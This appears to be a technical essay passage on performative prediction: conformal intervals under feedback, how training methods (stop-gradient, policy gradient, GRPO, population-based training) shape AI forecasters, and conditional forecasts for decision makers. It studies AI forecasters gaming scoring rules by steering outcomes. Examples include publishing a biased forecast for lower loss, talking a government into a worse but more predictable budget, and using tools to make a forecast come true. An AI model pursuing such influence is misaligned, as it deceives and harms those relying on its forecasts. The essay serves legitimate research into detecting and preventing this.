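Once people react to the interval, the next error no longer comes from the same process as the past ones. Two housing markets react in opposite ways. The nervous market is the earlier one in which the true standard deviation is $5 + 0.5s$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation that the published 90% interval implies. In the cautious market, a wide interval steadies prices, and the true standard deviation is $15 - 0.5s$. Before the office published any interval, the standard deviation was 5 in the nervous market and 15 in the cautious one. Each round,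 the office sets the width from the latest errors and has enough of them to measure the required width exactly.

| Round | Nervous market: interval | Coverage | Cautious market: interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.2 | 73% | ±24.7 | 99.9% |
| 2 | ±12.3 | 84% | ±12.3 | 73% |
| 3 | ±14.4 | 88% | ±18.5 | 95% |
| 4 | ±15.4 | 89% | ±15.4 | 87% |

The same procedure produces an interval that is far too narrow in one market and far too wide in the other. Repeating it brings the interval to ±16.4 in both markets, where coverage is 90%. The interval converges for the same reason that retraining converges when the response is weak enough.

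### Coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what an office can guarantee at such a resting point. In their model, the outcomes depend on the predictor $f$ in use, and $D(f)$ is the resulting distribution. They measure changes in this distribution by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The response is *L-sensitive* if

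$$\mathrm{TV}(D(f),D(g)) \le L \cdot d(f,g)$$

for any two predictors a distance $d(f,g)$ apart. The equilibrium is a performatively stable predictor $f^*$, and the goal is an interval that covers the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ under $D(f^*)$.

One example in the paper is a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff score. If receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by at most $\lambda$, and the density of applicants at any score is at most $B$, then $L = \lambda B$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 (20 percentage points) and $B$ is 3, then $L$ is 0.6.

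The bank first retrains until its predictor is within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium. It then fixes the predictor, collects fresh outcomes and sets the width from those errors. Coverage at equilibrium is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - L\varepsilon.$$

The proof has two steps. First, the usual ranking argument, applied to fresh errors, gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under the current predictor. Second, moving from the current outcomes to the equilibrium outcomes changes the probability of any event, including coverage, by at most $L\varepsilon$.

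The guarantee requires that an equilibrium exist and that $L$ be below 1. It also assumes that $D$ depends only on $f$, so outcomes can respond to the predictor but not to the width of the interval. In the nervous market, setting a new width changes the outcomes again, so even recent errors are out of date once the office uses them to set the width.

### The price of performativity

The feedback also magnifies small estimation errors. Suppose the true probability of an event is $a + 0.9p$ when the office publishes $p$. The equilibrium is 80% if $a$ is 0.08 and 90% if $a$ is 0.09. This change in $a$ moves the true probability by one percentage point at any fixed forecast, but it moves the equilibrium by ten. In general, feedback multiplies such a difference by $1/(1-L)$, which is 10 here because $L = 0.9$.

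Mahrous and Di Pietro define the price of performativity as the factor $1/(1-L)^2$ by which the required sample grows. The factor is squared because measuring a probability ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as much data. It is 4 at $L = 0.5$, about 11 at $L = 0.7$ and 100 at $L = 0.9$. They prove that no informative method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Retraining, averaging the later models and then calibrating comes close to this factor if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Their method for more general losses has a guarantee that grows as $1/(1-L)^3$.

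When $L \ge 1$, no method can guarantee both coverage and an informative answer in every possible world. The proof uses two worlds that are almost impossible to tell apart from data. In one, an event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, up to a limit near certainty, so the equilibrium is near 100%. In the other, the event is always slightly less likely than the forecast, and the equilibrium is near 0%. An office that cannot tell which world it is in has to answer "yes or no", which covers every outcome but is uninformative. Perdomo's calibrated forecasts exist even in this case, because a probability of 50% can be right on average without ruling out either outcome.

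These results are about coverage at equilibrium, which the office may never exactly reach. If it stops retraining and keeps its current predictor, the first step of the proof already gives it 90% coverage on the outcomes it faces, for any $L$. The added difficulty arises only if it wants a guarantee about coverage at the equilibrium itself. The impossibility result is also a worst case over all worlds with a given $L$, so a particular market with strong feedback may still be easy to learn.

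$L$ depends on the units of the predictor. If the house-price index has a standard deviation of 10 and its mean moves half as far as the published mean, $L$ is about 0.02 per point, or 2 per hundred points. For a yes/no event, $L$ is the slope of the response. For unbounded outcomes, an $L$ below 1 does not ensure that retraining converges. For example, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves twice as far as the forecast, $L$ is 0.8, but retraining under squared error diverges. The paper's result on retraining therefore needs a further condition, such as outcomes between 0 and 1, though the bound $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$ holds without it.

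### What the simulations found

Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated how many observations it takes to bring coverage within two percentage points of the 90% target when the forecast influences the outcome. Outcomes were normal with mean $0.3 + L\theta$, where $\theta$ was the forecast, and they ran each setting 2,000 times. The number needed was roughly $107/(1-L)^2 + 97$, or about 200 observations without feedback, 525 at $L = 0.5$ and 1,290 at $L = 0.7$. These increases, by factors of 2.6 and 6.3, were smaller than the theoretical 4 and 11 because part of the requirement did not depend on the feedback.

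The coverage bound held in the same model but was loose. With $L = 0.5$ and a forecast 0.4 away from equilibrium, it guarantees only 70% coverage, while a direct calculation gives 88%.

A simulation tested the impossibility result using the two worlds from the proof, which became more alike as the sample grew. With 500 observations, the method failed in about 74% of runs. With 5,000 or more, it failed in every run, almost always by answering "yes or no".

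Another experiment used a public credit dataset with simulated borrowers who changed their details in response to the model. Coverage of intervals based on old data fell well below 90% as the manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals noticeably wider.

Prediction intervals give a range for the next outcome, but the office may also want to know how precisely it has estimated the equilibrium. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, construct confidence regions for the stable model's parameters. In their experiments, regions that did not account for errors carried over from earlier rounds were too small, even after repeated retraining.

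### Safety margins that change behaviour

The width of a prediction interval can affect the outcome when a robot uses it as a safety margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulates vehicles that predict one another's paths and keep a conformal margin around each predicted position. A vehicle with a larger margin swerves more, and the others respond, which changes the prediction errors.

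Their method deploys a margin, records 250 new encounters, computes the margin those errors require and moves most of the way towards it. They prove that the margin converges if changing it, and so changing how the other vehicles behave, always changes the next calibrated margin by a smaller amount. In the experiments, the permitted miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without any crashes.

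| Method | Misses, two vehicles | Success | Misses, three vehicles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate over four rounds | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

As in the two housing markets, calibrating only once erred in opposite directions. The margin was so large with two vehicles that some runs ended in deadlock, and much too small with three. Recalibration alone slightly exceeded the permitted 10% with three vehicles, and when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer, the margins began to drift again. This drift suggests that their convergence condition, which is hard to check in advance, did not hold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead adds a correction for the shift that each new margin may cause.

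Recalibration can leave people exposed in the early rounds, as the 73% coverage in the nervous market illustrates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid this by starting from a threshold $\lambda$ so cautious that it causes no losses, and relaxing it in steps. Each step goes to the lowest new threshold that satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \le \alpha.$$

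Here $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss that the new threshold would have caused on the latest data, $c$ allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for people's reaction to the change. If $\tau$ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, with high probability every threshold along the way keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$. The user therefore needs an upper limit on the strength of the reaction before starting.

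The method was tested on credit data with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk to get automatic approval. The loss was the share of applicants who were approved and then fell seriously behind on payments, and its limit was set at 30%. In 1,000 runs per setting, the final loss almost always lay between 21.8% and 30% when $\tau$ was 1 or 2. The estimated upper limit on the sensitivity was 1.38, so at $\tau = 1$ the method worked with a somewhat smaller allowance than the theorem requires.

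Covering an outcome can be treated as controlling a risk, because a miss is a loss of 1, and Li and colleagues include prediction sets in their set-up. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that the two are not the same, but the actual obstacle is narrower. Li and colleagues' theorem requires a loss that changes continuously with the threshold, and the loss from a miss jumps from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues smoothed a similar jump in the credit experiment and say that the theory extends to such losses.

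Another approach is to prepare for the worst reaction. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) calibrates against a range of ways people might alter their data. On three datasets with a 90% target, standard intervals or label sets covered 15% to 76% of cases under such manipulation, while the paper's method covered 87% to 92% but produced larger intervals or sets. The method assumes that the outcome stays fixed, which is reasonable for a spammer who rewords a message, since the message is still spam, but not for a housing market, where people's reactions can change prices.

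Gibbs and Candès's method works without a model of the reaction. It widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Its long-run coverage approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes that react to the intervals. With their step size, coverage is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target after about 3,600 forecasts, or 14 years of trading days. To ensure this, the method must sometimes publish an interval that contains every possible value, or an empty one.

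### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. A forecasting office can reach 90% coverage with uninformative intervals by publishing one that contains every possible value nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time. The interval score also penalizes width, which encourages informative intervals but brings back the reward for influencing the outcome.

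A coverage requirement can remove some of this reward. In the nervous market, the range with the best interval score covers only 79% of outcomes. If the office also requires 90% coverage of the outcomes that follow, the best-scoring range that meets this requirement is the accurate one, ±16.4.

The requirement does not help when people react only to the midpoint. Moving both ends of a 90% interval outwards by one point adds 2 to the width penalty and reduces the expected penalty for misses by 20 times the probability of a miss. The best width therefore has a miss rate of exactly 10%, even if the forecaster has shifted the midpoint to make prices steadier, so an auditor who checked only coverage would not detect the shift.

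Two accurate intervals can earn very different scores. Suppose buyers stay in the market if the midpoint of the published interval is at least 85, and the index then follows N(100, 10²). If the midpoint is lower, they withdraw, few houses sell, and the index follows N(70, 5²). The office has two accurate 90% intervals to choose from.

| Published interval | Index that follows | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
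|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6 to 116.4 | N(100, 10²) | 90% | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41.3 |
| 61.8 to 78.2 | N(70, 5²) | 90% | 16.4 | 4.2 | 20.6 |

Conformal recalibration keeps the market in whichever state it starts, because the latest errors are consistent with whichever of the two intervals is published. A forecaster that minimises the interval score publishes an interval of 61.8 to 78.2 and causes the slump, because prices are easier to predict in a slump.

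## How the training method decides what an AI forecaster optimises

Under the same scoring rule, one AI system might leave the housing market as it is while another steers it into a slump. The difference depends on how training uses scores to adjust the system and on whether the system's forecasts could affect the outcomes in its training data.

### Two gradients

Most AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system in the direction that lowers its loss fastest. When the forecast affects the outcome, the expected loss $S(p,R(p))$ depends on the forecast $p$ in two places, so its derivative has two terms:

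$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p,R(p)) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial S}{\partial p}(p,q)}_{\text{fit to the outcomes}} + \underbrace{R'(p)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial q}(p,q)}_{\text{influence on the outcomes}}, \qquad q = R(p).$$

For a yes/no question under the Brier score, this is $2(p-R(p)) + R'(p)(1-2p)$.

Suppose the office publishes $p$, records the outcome $y$ as 1 or 0, and then differentiates the loss $(p-y)^2$, treating $y$ as a fixed number. The derivative is $2(p-y)$, which averages $2(p-R(p))$. This derivative, which engineers call a stop-gradient, omits the influence term because the calculation does not trace the outcome back to the forecast that helped to produce it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the entropy of the score is smooth and curved everywhere, the average stop-gradient is zero at fixed points and nowhere else.

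A policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps the influence term, and the office can use it without knowing $R$. The system varies its forecasts at random, the office publishes them, and training makes the forecasts that scored well more common. Forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict tend to score well, so training reinforces them.

The earlier question about inflation above 2% shows the difference. The true probability was $0.42 + 0.3p$, where $p$ was the published forecast. The accurate forecast was 0.6, but 0.675 had the lowest expected Brier loss. The table gives the expected loss of each report for each published forecast.

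| Published forecast | True probability | Loss from reporting 0.6 | Loss from reporting 0.675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6000 | 0.2400 | 0.2456 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.2355 | 0.2378 |

The stop-gradient compares forecasts along a row, where the outcomes stay the same, and 0.6 has the lower loss in both rows. The policy gradient compares each forecast under the outcomes it brings about. The loss is then 0.2400 for 0.6 and 0.2378 for 0.675, so it favours 0.675.

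Starting from a forecast of 0.5, with a step size of 0.25 and enough data to average out the noise, the two methods give the following forecasts.

| Step | Stop-gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.656 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.673 |

Because real outcomes are noisy, the office would have to publish each of the two forecasts about 30,000 times before the difference in their average losses reached twice its standard error. But when the slope of the response was 0.9, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 cut the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.04, and about five forecasts of each kind would be enough to detect that. A policy gradient would therefore take much longer to exploit weak influence than strong influence.

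Other training methods also reward a forecast for its influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues mention Q-learning, which here would estimate the average score of every possible forecast and then choose the one with the highest estimate. Training the system on a simulated market has the same effect if engineers let the gradient pass through the simulation. They can prevent this with the stop-gradient function in common machine-learning software.

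The training method matters just as much for continuous outcomes. In the housing market example, where the true standard deviation was $5 + 0.5s$, a stop-gradient leads to the accurate spread under all three scores, as retraining did. A policy gradient leads to the overly narrow forecast that each score rewards.

### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the stop-gradient result as a game between two players, which they call the oracle game. One player chooses the forecast $p$ and minimises its loss $S(p,q)$ by matching the other player's belief $q$. The other player chooses $q$ and minimises its loss $S(q,R(p))$ by matching $R(p)$, the outcomes that the forecast brings about. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This requires $p = q = R(p)$, so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points.

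If the forecast is 0.675 and the belief is 0.6225, the forecaster does better by lowering the forecast to 0.6225. The belief then falls to about 0.607, the forecaster follows, and both approach 0.6. If the forecaster instead moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it chooses 0.675. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the two players could be parts of a single AI system, one making predictions and the other updating beliefs.

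The game also applies to an AI system that reasons about its own forecast, and the answer then depends on the system's decision theory. Suppose the office runs two identical copies of its system and scores both, but publishes only one copy's forecast. The unpublished forecast has no effect on inflation, but it will almost certainly equal the published one.

If the filed copy uses evidential decision theory, it judges each report by what it would expect given that it made that report. A report of 0.675 is evidence that the published forecast is also 0.675, so the copy expects a loss of 0.2378 and prefers this to 0.2400. If it uses causal decision theory, it judges each report by what the report would change. Its report doesn't affect inflation, so it compares losses along a row of the table. Its only "ratifiable" choice is 0.6, meaning the only one that still looks best once the copy expects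 to make it.

Causal reasoning does not make the published copy honest, because its forecast affects inflation. A causal reasoner counts that effect and also reports 0.675. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore limit the result to an agent that sees no causal link from its forecast to the outcome probabilities. If people read and react to a forecast, the system making it will be honest only if it leaves its influence out of what it optimises, whichever decision theory it uses.

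The same distinction appears in the definition of regret, which compares a forecaster's record with the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the alternatives on the outcomes that actually occurred. They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret by this definition shrinks to zero exactly when average inaccuracy does. Jagadeesan and co-authors (2022) instead judge each alternative on the outcomes it would have brought about. A forecaster that always publishes 0.6 has zero regret under the first definition but 0.00225 per forecast under the second.

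### Language models trained on past events

Researchers also use policy gradients to train language models to forecast, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, each ending in a forecast. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scores were the Brier, log and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, one emphasising low probabilities and the other probabilities near 50%. The team used yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The model saw only news from before each question's cutoff date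 and made eight attempts per question. The results below are losses, and the calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
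| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rewards favour the same report in theory, but they produced somewhat different forecasters after 200 training steps. The table shows only one training run per reward. When the team repeated the Brier and log runs with other random seeds, the small differences between the two rewards' overall scores were not consistent.

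Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast, using 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates, searching only news available by then, and received a reward based on its Brier score. On 230 later events, its Brier score, summed over all answer options, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on only one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668.

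They used both Brier and log rewards to test a common step in GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. This step changes what the model optimises even when it has no influence. In large groups, training aims at a distorted probability for each outcome $k$,

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k},$$

where $q(k)$ is the correct probability and $\sigma_k$ is how much the attempts' scores would vary if $k$ occurred. Suppose the correct probability is 70% and the attempts are all close to 70%. Under the Brier score, the attempts' scores vary less if the event happens than if it doesn't, in a ratio of 3 to 7, so training aims at about 84%. In the experiments, this step made forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. An influential forecaster may also exaggerate, so overconfidence alone is not evidence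 that a model is seeking influence.

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested CRPS and Brier rewards while training GPT-OSS-20B to forecast how much faster a piece of graphics-processor code would run than a reference version. The model spread its probability over eight ranges of speed. It earned one point if the range it rated most likely was correct, plus a bonus based on either the CRPS or the Brier score. The Brier bonus cut the calibration error from 0.441 to 0.335, but the CRPS bonus cut it only to 0.416, about as much as training with no bonus.

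The scaling of the bonuses may explain this. A forecast that puts all its probability on a range next to the correct one loses one point under the Brier bonus but only a seventh of a point under the CRPS bonus. The CRPS therefore added little to the reward for picking the right range. The result is weak evidence about how the two scores compare as training rewards.

In all three projects, the outcomes were already on record when training began. Turtel and colleagues used resolved events. Ye and colleagues trained in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays resolved Polymarket events. Khan and colleagues used running times they had already measured. A forecast cannot change an outcome that is already fixed, so $R'(p)$ is zero, the influence term disappears, and a policy gradient points the same way as a stop-gradient. These models received no reward for influence, though their training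 method would have rewarded it if their forecasts could have affected the outcomes.

### What such a model does once people read its forecasts

A model trained on past events could have learned any of several rules that give the same forecasts on those events. Suppose inflation would have a 57% chance of exceeding 2% if the office published nothing. Three possible rules give different forecasts once the office starts to publish.

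| Rule | Forecast | True probability that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody will read it | 0.57 | 0.591 |
| Match the outcomes that will follow | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minimise the expected loss | 0.675 | 0.6225 |

We can't tell these rules apart by scoring forecasts on past questions. Treutlein and Hudson argue that a system trained on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering gives it no advantage on that data. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even if training set the right incentives, a model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

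This could happen through search inside the model. A model that reasons at length before it answers might consider several possible reports, estimate how well each would score, and choose the best. On past questions, this is a good way to find an accurate forecast, so training could reinforce it. After publication, the same procedure leads to a report of 0.675 if the model's estimates account for how readers will react. Engineers could also build this search themselves by generating many forecasts and publishing the one to which another model assigns the highest expected score.

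Researchers could tell a trained model how readers will respond, ask it for the forecast that the office will publish, and compare its answer with the three figures in the table. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a frontier language model, so we don't know which rule these models follow.

### Selection between models

Even if each model trains with a stop-gradient, choosing between models can bring the influence term back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a system repeatedly predicts two random quantities with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected loss in the current round. If the system predicts more than 0.5 for one quantity, the other loses all its variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore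 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes a later outcome more predictable.

Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited their influence on the outcome. Population-based training trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, systems in large populations often learned to make the inaccurate prediction. Each copy still learned by gradient descent, but the selection step compared copies whose past predictions had made their own worlds more or less predictable.

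The same behaviour also arose without selection between copies. In another test, cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. The learner was supposed to maximise only the current round's score, and therefore never cooperate, but Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for having cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating therefore appeared to score about as well as not cooperating. This resembles the evidential reasoning of the filed copy, because the learner treated its action as a sign of favourable conditions that the action did not cause.

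Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made it change users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit their influence. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they did not benefit from their own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Nobody appears to have published a version of these tests for language-model forecasters.

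Engineers can also reward influence over outcomes when they choose which version of a model to keep. Ye and colleagues chose using resolved events, so their choice did not reward influence. A statistics office would reward influence if it kept whichever model had the best record on published forecasts.

### Training on live outcomes

Some training now uses events that have not happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models for eight days. Each evening the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 yes/no questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would fall within a certain range. A day later, the system looked up the answers and trained the models with GRPO and a Brier reward. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The paper does not discuss whether the models could influence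 the outcomes. They probably had almost no influence, since the system stored the forecasts and the models' only tool was web search.

Forecasts can also affect training data by determining which outcomes are measured. After training, Khan and colleagues used their model to pick the most promising quarter of new programs for measurement. They point out that a long-running search of this kind produces its own training data. The forecasts cannot change how fast a program runs, but a model trained on the results might score better by recommending programs whose speed is easy to predict.

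If people do react to the forecasts, GRPO offers some protection against training the forecaster to influence the outcome. Suppose the inflation office publishes one attempt from each group and scores the whole group on the outcome that follows. The published attempt changes the outcome for the whole group, so GRPO compares attempts along a row of the earlier loss table, where 0.6 has a lower loss than 0.675. When the attempts are close together, subtracting the group average cancels the influence term, and training moves towards the accurate forecast.

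This protection disappears if each attempt has its own outcome. For example, if a hospital gave different forecasts to similar patients and compared the scores, a forecast that made patients' behaviour more predictable would receive full credit for doing so.

Comparing attempts within a group also doesn't remove the reward for influencing the outcome if the model can act on the world through its tools. Suppose one of four attempts causes the event and forecasts it with certainty, while the other three forecast 60%. That attempt has a Brier loss of 0 and the others 0.16 each, so training reinforces both the forecast and the action that made it come true.

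## Forecasts that guide a decision maker

An AI system that has no tools can still change the outcome if someone reads its forecasts before making a choice. Suppose a government is deciding between two budgets and asks an AI adviser how fast the economy would grow under each. The adviser gives a *conditional forecast*, a set of forecasts with one for each action the government could take. This form can ensure that an accurate answer exists, but the adviser may still score better by giving a false one.

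### When the target stays put

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives a numerical example of a self-defeating forecast like the earlier one about Covid-19. The chance of a bad outcome is 80% if the authorities do nothing and 25% if they intervene, and they intervene if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast is accurate, but the pair "80% without intervention, 25% with it" is accurate whatever the authorities do.

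The pair works because, once we know the action $A$, the forecast $F$ has no further effect on the outcome $Y$. Boeken and colleagues call such a target *forecast-invariant*:

$$P(Y \mid A, do(F)) = P(Y \mid A).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $F$, so it is the only accurate conditional forecast, and the adviser doesn't need to search for a fixed point.

Forecast-invariance can fail if the forecast also affects the outcome other than through the decision it guides. The inflation forecast affected inflation through wage settlements as well as through the central bank's interest rate. If the office forecasts inflation separately for each interest rate, unions still read the figures, so inflation at any given rate depends on what the office published. The office would also have to condition on the wage settlement. With five possible interest rates and five possible settlements, it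 would need 25 forecasts, and each year's outcome would test only one of them.

Boeken and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that blocking every such route is necessary as well as sufficient if all we know is which variables can affect which. Suppose some route bypasses the action. Inflation might then average 3% at every interest rate if the forecast gives 2% for at least one rate, and 2% at every rate otherwise. No conditional forecast would be accurate. This example, like the Covid-19 threshold, relies on a jump. If people respond smoothly, an accurate conditional forecast may still exist, but it is again a fixed point, and the adviser can influence the outcome even after the action is settled.

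The target can also change with the forecast when the decision maker knows something that the adviser doesn't. Suppose the central bank's own data show strong price pressure half the time, and the bank raises its rate if they do or if the office's figures are high. After a rise, inflation averages 3% if the pressure was strong and 2% if it was not. When the office's figures are high, the bank always raises the rate, so inflation after a rise averages 2.5%. When they are low, the bank raises the rate only under strong pressure, so the average is 3%. Average inflation after a rise therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects nothing except the rate. Boeken and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

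### Steering the choice

A strictly proper score can reward a false report even when the target is forecast-invariant, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. In the version Boeken and colleagues give, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and the decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the adviser honestly reports 50% and 25%, the decision maker picks the better option, and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one, the decision maker picks the worse one. The forecast for that option is accurate, and the adviser's expected loss falls to about 0.19.

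The adviser faces no penalty for the false figure of 20%, because nobody finds out how the better option would have turned out. An auditor who checked the adviser's record would see that forecasts of 25% were followed by success a quarter of the time.

The three continuous scores create the same incentive. Suppose growth in percent would follow N(2, 3²) under budget A and N(1.5, 1²) under budget B, and the government chooses the budget with the higher forecast mean.

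| Adviser's report | Budget chosen | CRPS | Log score | Interval score, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for both | A | 1.69 | 2.52 | 12.4 |
| Mean for A lowered to 1% | B | 0.56 | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| Mean for B raised to just over 2% | B | 0.63 | 1.54 | 4.7 |

Talking down budget A cuts the adviser's expected CRPS by two-thirds and expected log loss by 1.10. The country loses half a percentage point of growth on average. The loss could be much larger, because none of these scores depends on the level of growth. If budget B led to an average contraction of 5%, the adviser would gain exactly as much by steering the government towards it.

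The bottom row of the table covers the case where budget A is the existing policy and the government already knows its effects. The adviser then can't make A look worse than it is, but it can exaggerate the growth that B would bring. If the government chooses B as a result, the adviser is scored on the exaggerated forecast. The exaggeration worsens its CRPS by 0.07, but the switch to a more predictable budget improves it by 1.13.

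Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it is accurate for every action the decision maker might take after reading it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is accurate for the actions the decision maker then has no chance of taking. The forecast is counterfactually wrong if it makes A look worse than it is, and observationally wrong if it makes B look better than it is.

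Their Theorem 2, the impossibility result mentioned earlier, shows that ordinary scores can't guarantee even observational correctness. It applies to any score for which some $P_0$, $P_1$ and $\tilde F$ satisfy

$$S(P_1,P_1) < S(\tilde F,P_1) < S(P_0,P_0).$$

Here $P_1$ is an outcome distribution that is easy to predict, $P_0$ is one that is hard to predict, and $\tilde F$ is a wrong forecast of $P_1$ that still scores better than a perfect forecast of $P_0$. The two budgets are an example under all three scores when the wrong forecast of growth under B is N(2, 1²).

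In the proof, the decision maker takes the easy action only if the adviser's forecast for it is exactly $\tilde F$. An accurate report therefore leads to the hard action and a larger expected loss.

Nobody decides in quite that way, but a simple cutoff can have the same effect. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, the options again succeed 50% and 25% of the time. The decision maker takes the 25% option only if its forecast is at least 40% and the other option's forecast is at most 40%. An adviser that reports 40% for both has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 if it reports honestly.

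Theorem 2 also applies when the decision maker sometimes ignores the advice and chooses at random, so random choice does not restore honesty unless the payment also changes. Suppose that, a third of the time, the decision maker tosses a coin between the options instead of applying the cutoffs. Both options now have some chance of being tested, but an honest forecaster still expects a loss of about 0.24, against 0.22 for reporting 40% twice, because the false report still makes the easy option more likely to be chosen.

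### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

The change that works is to divide the score by the probability of the action taken, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, propose. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the decision maker takes action $a$ after reading the forecast. If it takes $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the adviser's loss is

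$$\frac{S(F_a,y)}{\pi_a}.$$

The adviser faces this loss with probability $\pi_a$, so the probabilities cancel in the expected loss:

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{S(F_a,P_a)}{\pi_a} = \sum_a S(F_a,P_a),$$

where $P_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes under action $a$. The right-hand side is what the adviser would expect if the decision maker could try every action and score every forecast. Steering the choice no longer changes the expected loss, and a strictly proper score makes honesty the best report for each action. In the coin-toss example, honesty now has an expected loss of 0.44 and reporting 40% twice has an expected loss of 0.47.

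Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and those less likely to be graded count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The method requires every action to have a positive probability, because an adviser has no reason to forecast carefully for an action that nobody will take. There are technical exceptions for isolated forecasts from a single adviser, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to be useful. The decision maker can read the forecasts before setting the probabilities and put 99% on the action it prefers, as long as the adviser expects every action to have some chance of being chosen.

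However, small probabilities make the payments very large. Suppose the government pays the adviser a fixed fee minus \$1,000 for each point of reweighted CRPS. The government chooses the budget with the higher forecast mean 99% of the time and the other budget 1% of the time. If the adviser is honest, its deductions are as follows.

| Budget taken | Probability | Average deduction | Deduction if growth is two standard deviations from its mean |
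|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | \$1,710 | \$4,400 |
| B | 1% | \$56,400 | \$145,000 |

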